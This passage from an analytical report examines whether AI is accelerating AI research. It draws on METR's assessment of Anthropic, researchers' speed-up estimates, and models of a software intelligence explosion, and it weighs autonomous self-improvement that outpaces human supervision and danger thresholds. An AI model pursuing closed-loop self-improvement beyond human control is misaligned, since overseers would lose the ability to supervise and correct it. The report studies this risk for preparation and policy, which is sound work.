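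Narayanan expects people to keep doing the parts of research that are hard to write down as tasks, and expects those parts to limit its overall speed. METR considered almost the same situation in its review of the February report and reached the opposite conclusion. It thinks progress could still become massively faster if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Neither side can settle this by reasoning alone. A few weeks after Narayanan's note, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which favours METR's view.

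Some sceptics distrust that estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the most useful evidence, and that the company was about to sell shares at a valuation it hoped would reach $1.4 trillion. A company in that position does benefit from appearing to progress quickly. But METR disclosed the redactions, and on the same day it published its opinion that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, which an evaluator trying to please its client would probably have left out.

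Other sceptics doubt only the end of Narayanan's chain. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, partly because each further step takes so many more resources. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. Someone who holds the multiplier view can agree with all of this. In the running example, research goes twice as fast for a while, so the successor arrives nine months early, and its early arrival does the damage even if the loop then fades.

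### Who is slow

The harder question for the multiplier view is whether slow adoption would protect people from dangerous models. It would probably protect them from harms that depend on many organisations changing how they work, such as mass unemployment. But an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a factory or persuade a regulator. Narayanan reports that AI agents have become much more accurate over about two years but only slightly more reliable, and that this makes businesses hesitate to use them. An intruder who can easily try again may accept a tool that fails most of the time. The need for physical work could still slow down a biological attack, but hacking has no such requirement, and Pachocki thinks AI agents will soon be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems.

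Defence, meanwhile, depends on institutions. Hospitals have to buy equipment, agencies have to write rules, and companies have to update old software. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adapt, defenders will be the slow ones, and each month they lose to automated research matters more. In this respect, their theory of slow change is one of the better arguments for worrying about the multiplier.

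Narayanan's view also gives little support to dropping the AI research threshold. He thinks it's good that people limit the speed of research, because this leaves them enough points at which to supervise it. He worries that this could change if AI ran the whole process, with each system building the next without people. He calls this closed loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than thresholds based on harm. He would therefore keep a limit on automated research and give less weight to the biological and cyber thresholds, which is nearly the reverse of the direct-testing objection.

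Narayanan and OpenAI disagree about how fast AI will change the world, but both think that fully autonomous self-improvement would be dangerous in itself. In September OpenAI wrote that it should wait until it is safe, and asked governments to preserve "meaningful human control". Narayanan welcomed a statement in which the company warned that people could lose practical control over research they no longer understand.

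### The disputed points

The three views part mainly on these questions:

- Would automated research still be dangerous if it went no faster than human research? On the direct-danger view it would, whereas on the multiplier view most of the danger would disappear.
- How much faster does overall progress become when AI does most of the research? Narayanan expects little change while people still do the parts that are hard to specify, and METR thinks the change could be massive.
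- Can a developer trust tests of a model that other AI systems helped to build and assess? The direct-testing objection needs the answer to be yes, and so does any count of lost months.
- Would companies hold back a model that crossed a danger threshold for as long as the safeguards took? If they would, and could keep it from thieves, its early arrival would do much less harm.
- Does slow adoption hold back attackers as much as defenders? Slow adoption is reassuring only if it does.
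- Does the speed-up reach every developer, or does one of them pull ahead? A shared speed-up mainly costs preparation time, while a private one also shifts power.

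## How faster research turns into less time before a threshold

In the running example, a company's dangerous successor arrives in month 9 instead of month 18. Both dates come from a short calculation that works for any danger threshold if we know how far away the threshold is and how fast AI is progressing. The calculation is harder if the pace changes, because an initial twofold speed-up may grow or fade before AI reaches the threshold.

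### The wait at a constant pace

Say that a model needs *D* times today's effective compute to reach a threshold, and that effective compute grows by a factor of *G* every year. After *T* years it has grown by *G* to the power *T*. The model reaches the threshold when this equals *D*, and solving for *T* gives the wait in years:

*T* = ln *D* ÷ ln *G*

In Anthropic's illustrative baseline, the yearly growth factor *G* is 9. A threshold at 27 times the current level is then ln 27 ÷ ln 9 = 3.30 ÷ 2.20 = 1.5 years away, or 18 months. If the pace doubles, *G* becomes 81 and the wait falls to 3.30 ÷ 4.39 = 0.75 years, or 9 months.

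Doubling the pace of progress squares *G*, which doubles ln *G* and halves the wait, however far away the threshold is. In general, speeding up progress by a factor of *s* divides the wait by *s*. At 1.5 times the baseline pace, the 18-month wait falls to 12 months, and at OpenAI's fivefold pace it falls to less than four.

The number of months lost depends on the distance to the threshold. Doubling the pace cuts preparation time from six months to three for a threshold that requires 3 times the current effective compute, and from 36 months to 18 for one that requires 729 times. The loss also depends on when the speed-up starts. If progress stays normal for six months, effective compute triples, and a threshold that was 27 times away is now 9 times away. If the pace then doubles, the remaining progress takes six months instead of twelve, so the threshold arrives in month 12.

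*D* is the weak point in the formula because, although companies test what their models can do, nobody has measured how much more effective compute a model would need before it could coach a graduate through making a pathogen. If *D* could be anywhere from 9 to 81, the wait would be 12 to 24 months at the baseline pace and 6 to 12 months at double pace. The formula is therefore better for estimating the share of the wait that faster research removes, which doesn't depend on *D*, than for predicting the date. That estimate still assumes that the danger in question grows with effective compute.

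### Why researchers have to speed up by more

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than double the research labour. Cotra shows this by working backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled.

AI tools speed up the search for better algorithms but not the growth of training compute, which still only triples each year on Anthropic's baseline. To reach 81-fold growth in a year, algorithms have to supply a 27-fold gain instead of a threefold one, and since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3 times. The lower end applies if algorithms account for two-thirds of baseline progress instead of half. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused are both uncertain.

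Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power reflecting its importance and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute stays fixed, research output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a researcher speed-up of 4 to 9.

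Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has run at double pace for several months has used up many of the easier improvements, so its researchers need more help to keep up that pace. She puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold, meaning that each researcher gets through ten days of work in a day. She warns that this is different from giving each researcher ten colleagues, who would duplicate work and wait for one another. She calls the estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

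The table below applies the same steps forwards, using Anthropic's baseline and Cotra's equal weights and leaving out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Researcher speed-up | Pace of algorithmic gains | Progress speed-up | Wait for a threshold 27 times away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 18 months |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× | 12 months |
| 9× | 3× | 2× | 9 months |
| 25× | 5× | 3× | 6 months |
| 100× | 10× | 5.5× | 3.3 months |

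### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead started with a figure for researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a researcher speed-up of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

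The result depends little on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding at least 23 times faster, which would free many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent most of their time on it, and a fivefold speed-up in coding is enough to explain the increase. Across a wide range between these cases, the result stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

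The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote longer code, by a factor that Kwa puts very roughly at 1.83. Adjusting for this, and for AI helping more with routine code than with important code, lowers the researcher speed-up to about 2. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

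To convert a researcher speed-up into a faster pace of research, Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. A researcher speed-up of 2.8 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a speed-up of 3.5. Most of the gap between that 3.5 and Cotra's range of 4 to 9 for a doubling comes from a step that Kwa leaves out. The formula seems to describe research output, while Anthropic's doubling also counts training compute. When training compute is included, Kwa's 1.77 becomes a progress speed-up of about 1.4, and the wait for the threshold 27 times away falls from 18 months to 13. Doubling overall progress would take a researcher speed-up of about 7.4, which is within Cotra's range.

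The two calculations broadly agree on how labour turns into progress but use different evidence. Kwa used code merged in the spring, and Cotra used an estimate of overall progress up to October.

### When a speed-up grows and when it fades

Assuming a constant doubling is a simplification, because progress would gradually slow towards its old rate if AI tools stayed exactly as good as they are now. Before AI helped much, companies kept up their pace by hiring more people and buying more computers each year, which made up for ideas getting harder to find. At double the pace, that growth is no longer enough, and as Cotra points out, the researcher speed-up has to keep rising to hold the new pace.

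But each new model is also a better research tool. Whether this is enough to keep progress accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles this workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner. This self-sustaining acceleration, with no extra computers or people, is usually called a software intelligence explosion. When *r* is below 1, each round of improvement adds too few researchers to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, and progress slows.

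Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through an example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, using the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, written for Epoch AI. On these figures, each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6, but new ideas also become harder to find, which roughly halves it. Progress ends up about 1.3 times as fast, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, the company completes nine in about 17 months and is then progressing more than ten times as fast as at the start.

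Other estimates of *r* fall on both sides of the line. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several:

| Estimate | Area of research | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
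| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that has done much of the modelling of software intelligence explosions. Only one of the four ranges lies wholly above 1. All four are based on a period when computing power was growing quickly. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, some gains that seem to come from researchers may have needed the extra computers, in which case *r* would be lower without them. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise *r*.

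### Before research is fully automated

These estimates describe a company whose AI systems do all the research, which no company has achieved. Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, therefore models research that is only partly automated. He objects to treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher, which would mean that enough first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves fast enough at the tasks it can already do and takes over new tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't slow down the research.

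On recent trends, AI seems to be taking over tasks more than fast enough for the loop. Efficiency is closer to the minimum, since each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient and the loop needs at least 2. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else in the model combined.

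*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop is now. It calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Its estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent and rising, which puts the loop much closer to sustaining itself than Naam's estimate does. The paper describes the 9 per cent figure as back-of-the-envelope, and it rests partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

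They also describe growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process becomes almost free, the total cost only halves, and further improvements to it save very little. AI might similarly use up the gains from tasks whose results are quick to check, such as making existing code run faster, before it gets much better at designing new kinds of model. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any one of these obstacles overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

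The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the feedback loop to outweigh the obstacles to it. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's report that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then forecast when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the best human team without any AI. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Their full model, in which automation feeds back into progress, gave a median of February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure, although it also started from a higher estimate of current ability. The forecast moved later when they also fitted the model to a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November,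 which is a reason both to take the acceleration seriously and to be careful with the model.

### Whether experiments hold the loop back

The most important objection to these models is that better software gives a company more automated researchers without giving it more computers for their experiments. If a million researchers have to wait for the same machines as a thousand did, most of them will be idle.

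Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the loop's speed depends on how easily labour can replace experiment compute. If researchers can make do with fewer, better-chosen experiments or with smaller ones, the loop can keep accelerating. If labour and compute are instead needed in fixed proportions, extra researchers add almost nothing without more compute. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

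Whitfill and Wu tested whether compute can replace research labour, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a larger share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect if compute can replace labour fairly easily. Their estimate of how easily one replaces the other was 2.58, where anything above 1 means that the two are good substitutes. But companies have also been training bigger models, and may need bigger experiments to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, measuring compute by how many experiments close to the size of the largest models a company could run. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to about zero, which implies that compute can barely replace labour.

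Neither result should carry much weight. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption weakens the second analysis most, because it makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year. It also fits badly with an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite that estimate in a later paper.

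The choice between the models therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers may become better at it. But some methods show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of compute but fairly small gains in those that use less. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for large training runs in the same proportion.

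Cotra's equal weighting of labour and compute lies between the extremes, and it turns the speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example into a slowdown. Suppose their figure for the effect of a larger workforce reflects researchers and computers growing together, as both did in the past. With the computers held fixed, doubling the number of researchers would then multiply the rate of progress by about 1.6 instead of 2.6. Harder ideas would still halve that rate, leaving it at about 0.8 times its previous level, so each doubling would take roughly a quarter longer than the last.

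Software-only models deliberately leave out the computers that companies keep buying. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by his formula raises research output about 1.6-fold a year with no help from AI. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, although this takes longer than improving software. A software feedback loop that would fade by itself could therefore still keep progress well above its old pace for some time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is evidence against an immediate limit, but it can't show what would happen if the supply of computers stopped growing.

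People who know this literature well still disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent, and that Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess estimate, puts it at around 20 per cent.

### The threshold 27 times away, with a changing pace

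The 27-fold distance consists of three threefold steps, each taking six months at the baseline pace. At a steady double pace, each step takes three months, so all three take nine months.

Now suppose each step speeds up research further, so that the progress speed-up rises by half with every step, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The steps take 3, 2 and 1.3 months, and the threshold arrives after 6.3 months. Chan and colleagues' figures imply a rise of about one half for each threefold gain in software. Assuming the same rise here is generous, because half of each step in Anthropic's baseline comes from extra computers and research is not yet fully automated.

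If the speed-up fades instead, with the gain over the baseline halving at every step, it falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25. The steps take 3, 4 and 4.8 months, so the threshold arrives after 11.8 months.

| Distance to the threshold | No speed-up | Steady doubling | Growing speed-up | Fading speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 27× | 18 months | 9 months | 6.3 months | 11.8 months |
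| 729× | 36 months | 18 months | 8.2 months | 28.6 months |

In the column for a growing speed-up, each step takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so even infinitely many steps would take only nine months in total, and any threshold would be reached within that time. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a result requires the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build to shrink towards zero. If that time has a minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to. The more useful question is how far the acceleration would go before something stopped it.

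Training runs limit the speed-up, since the largest can take three months or more. If every threefold step needed a new three-month run, started only after the previous one finished, the speed-up could never grow beyond the original doubling. The threshold 27 times away would again take nine months to reach, and the one 729 times away would again take eighteen. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its main training or by getting more than a threefold gain from a single run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

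In this example, whether the speed-up will grow or fade makes no difference to when a threshold one step away is reached, but it makes a difference of about twenty months for one 729 times away. People preparing for the nearer threshold therefore mainly need to know the current pace. The companies could narrow the uncertainty about the farther one by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

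## How much AI is speeding up AI progress now

Most of what the public knows about the current pace concerns one company, Anthropic, and comes from one outside evaluator, METR. Before METR published its assessment in November 2026, people had to judge the pace from benchmark trends, a few small experiments and engineers' opinions of how much AI helped them. METR used the same kinds of evidence but also spent eleven weeks inside the company.

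### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news summary of the assessment. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not use the models or ask to.

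Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that can be graded. The team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's capabilities index. METR assigned each model a date, which for an unreleased model was the day most Anthropic employees could start using it, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the last year as it had previously made in two.

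The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The result also depends on which models go into the fit and on what the index assumes about difficulty. For example, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent on a benchmark is a small improvement in ability if the last few tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are far harder. Under other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

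If progress on the index carries over to a danger threshold that is 18 months away at the old pace, the choice of analysis changes the wait by up to ten months:

| Analysis of the index | Speed-up | Wait for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1× | 16 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× | 13 months |
| Main analysis, bottom of the interval | 1.5× | 12 months |
| Main analysis | 1.9× | 9.5 months |
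| Main analysis, top of the interval | 2.8× | 6.4 months |
| Highest alternative | 2.9× | 6.2 months |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the drop to 1.4 as one of the assessment's important limitations. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop and does not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the later rise looks steeper than it was and the lower figure is more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that adding other developers' models distorts the trend.

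### What Anthropic redacted

Most of METR's best evidence is missing because Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, though METR had the right to disclose where the removals mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, readers can't see key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive.

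Outsiders can still examine the index trend, whose possible fits range from 1.1 to 2.9, but they can't check how METR got from that range to "about twice" or why it credits AI with most of the increase.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Someone who read the full report would therefore know more than the public but still be unsure.

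METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the process. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR adds that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

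These pressures would make METR reluctant to criticise Anthropic. It is less obvious that they would make METR exaggerate the speed-up, because its figure was higher than Anthropic's public one. In its public August report, Anthropic had described AI's effect on its research as large but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

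### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, and if the index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it rise about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project based its forecast on that 1.7 figure. METR says the 80 per cent estimate is substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

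The interviews show why the split is hard to estimate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI with so much are redacted.

AI is mostly helping people do AI research rather than replacing them. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

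Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's true share of the acceleration is below half. When researchers can test more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and some of the extra progress then comes from that compute. METR's confident statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

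Greenblatt's formula for the speed of software progress raises labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as effective and their company also gives them four times the experiment compute, software progress becomes four times as fast under the formula. Labour alone would have made it 2.1 times as fast and compute alone 1.9 times, so labour supplies 55 per cent of the combined gain, measured in doublings. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent attributes about 44 per cent to AI.

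One fair reply is that if Anthropic bought the computers because AI had made them more useful, then AI is indirectly responsible for that part too. The distinction makes no difference today to somebody who only wants to know how soon a danger will arrive, since the models improve just as fast either way, but it matters for what happens next. If experiment compute supplies half of the gain, then the acceleration depends on a supply of chips that can't grow as fast as software can improve, and a government could slow it by limiting research compute, as Tadepalli concludes. The distinction also matters for Anthropic's AI research threshold, which requires automation to be a plausible cause of much of a doubling.

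### A one-time jump or a faster trend

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models scored well above the earlier trend. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same. He thinks METR's data on unreleased models rules this out. With those models included, the estimate rose to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic safety report.

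In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways as a check, such as without the trend lines, and with only Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models or only the largest model of each period. Two of the unreleased models appear on the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, about three weeks of progress at the current trend. They are probably versions of those public models, so they add less independent evidence than two separate models would. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone doesn't explain the data, but finds that a jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well.

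The two explanations have different consequences for preparation. A one-time jump brings every threshold closer, but people can then go back to planning on the old pace. A steeper trend keeps reducing the time left to prepare. On dprkay's reading, some of that time has already been lost, and a threshold that would be 18 months from today at the old pace would arrive in 11 months instead of 9.5.

Measurement noise makes it hard to see a change of pace quickly. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3 on its index, with a range of 129.9 to 138.7. That range includes the scores of the June 2024 version and of a Google model from February 2025. When one model's error range covers nearly eight months of releases, a high score for a new model is little evidence of whether the trend has changed.

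In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the history of four measures, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. To test how well each curve forecasts, it fitted the curve to the early data, compared its predictions with what happened over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a better test than asking which curve fits the past most closely, because a curve that bends only to follow noise usually predicts badly. Epoch AI also checked whether its ranking of the curves held when it removed single data points.

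Two separate straight lines gave the best forecasts on three measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics score. One line described ordinary models and the other described reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers may have neglected that kind of task in recent training, or a year of data from before the reasoning models may be too little to show a change in the trend.

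Reasoning models arrived in 2024, so the acceleration that Epoch AI describes falls within METR's baseline period. METR's estimated doubling is therefore measured against a rate that may already have been rising, and it would be larger if measured against the pace of 2023. More importantly, a new training method sped up progress two- or threefold while AI was doing little of the research. So an acceleration does not by itself show that AI is automating research, and in Anthropic's case the claim that it does rests largely on evidence that nobody outside the company can see.

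Epoch AI also warns that all three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks. METR's "well-specified tasks" have a similar bias, and METR is uncertain how far its result extends to messier work.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic similarly argues in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report, that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. By then, models were also reaching the limits of the benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

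The evidence from inside AI companies in June was mostly about code. The Decoder reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, a share that had been low before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That share doesn't measure how much the code improves the models, and neither does the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Kwa estimated that the eightfold rise corresponds to a researcher speed-up of only about 2.5 times.

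Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI has automated, and published a chart of it in September. Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation Mowshowitz quotes, projects from these data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. This implies that people still led most of the research in the autumn of 2026. The measured share depends on someone's judgment of whether an AI system led a piece of work or only produced most of the code and text. Projecting it forward also assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does. Responding to the chart, Narayanan objected that automating tasks doesn't guarantee faster progress.

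Anthropic's estimates of overall pace are closer to what METR measured. In its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's results, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.5 or more. That is within METR's range but well below 2, so the company's public estimate was again the more cautious one.

### Asking researchers and timing them

Researchers report much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In the spring, staff had reported a fourfold gain from an earlier Mythos model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that the real speed-up for researchers was about 1.55 times, or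 1.75 times for engineering alone. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

To find out why such reports run high, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and doctoral students, between February and April 2026. The survey distinguished speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from value, meaning how much more useful the work is as a whole. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. The gain in speed is large, but the gain in value is small because nobody would have spent a week on the dashboard. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

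Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged this in the past. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well be keener on AI than the rest.

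The staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report had only 16 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had summarised the results wrongly by counting a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended larger samples and finer answer options, and has since suggested asking managers or productivity specialists about the value their colleagues produce.

The past misjudgments that METR's staff had in mind come from a trial it ran between February and June 2025, which compared how 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks with and without AI tools. The tools made the developers about 20 per cent slower, yet they overestimated AI's effect on their working time by some 40 percentage points. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent retrospectively put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3. The trial gives reason to doubt this estimate but doesn't disprove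 it, because it covered only a few specialists working on software they knew very well.

The trial is now a poor guide to the present because the tools have improved so much. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trust its data. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so their absence makes the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

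One way around the problem is to let everybody use AI but vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Nobody has to give up AI, and the design measures time instead of relying on participants' opinions. But the pilot covered a single task with an obvious score, the kind of task on which AI has improved most. It also compared one model with another, so the result leaves out whatever help Opus 4.6 already gave.

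The experiments and the survey suggest a way to correct the Slack polls for exaggeration. In the spring, staff reported gains about 2.6 times as large as Greenblatt thought they were, and METR's respondents reported roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much gain in speed as in value. Dividing October's twelvefold figure by these ratios gives a researcher speed-up of between 4.6 and 8 times. This estimate is crude, because the questions differed and the exaggeration may have changed, but it falls inside the range that Cotra calculated for a doubling of overall progress.

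### OpenAI, Google and the industry as a whole

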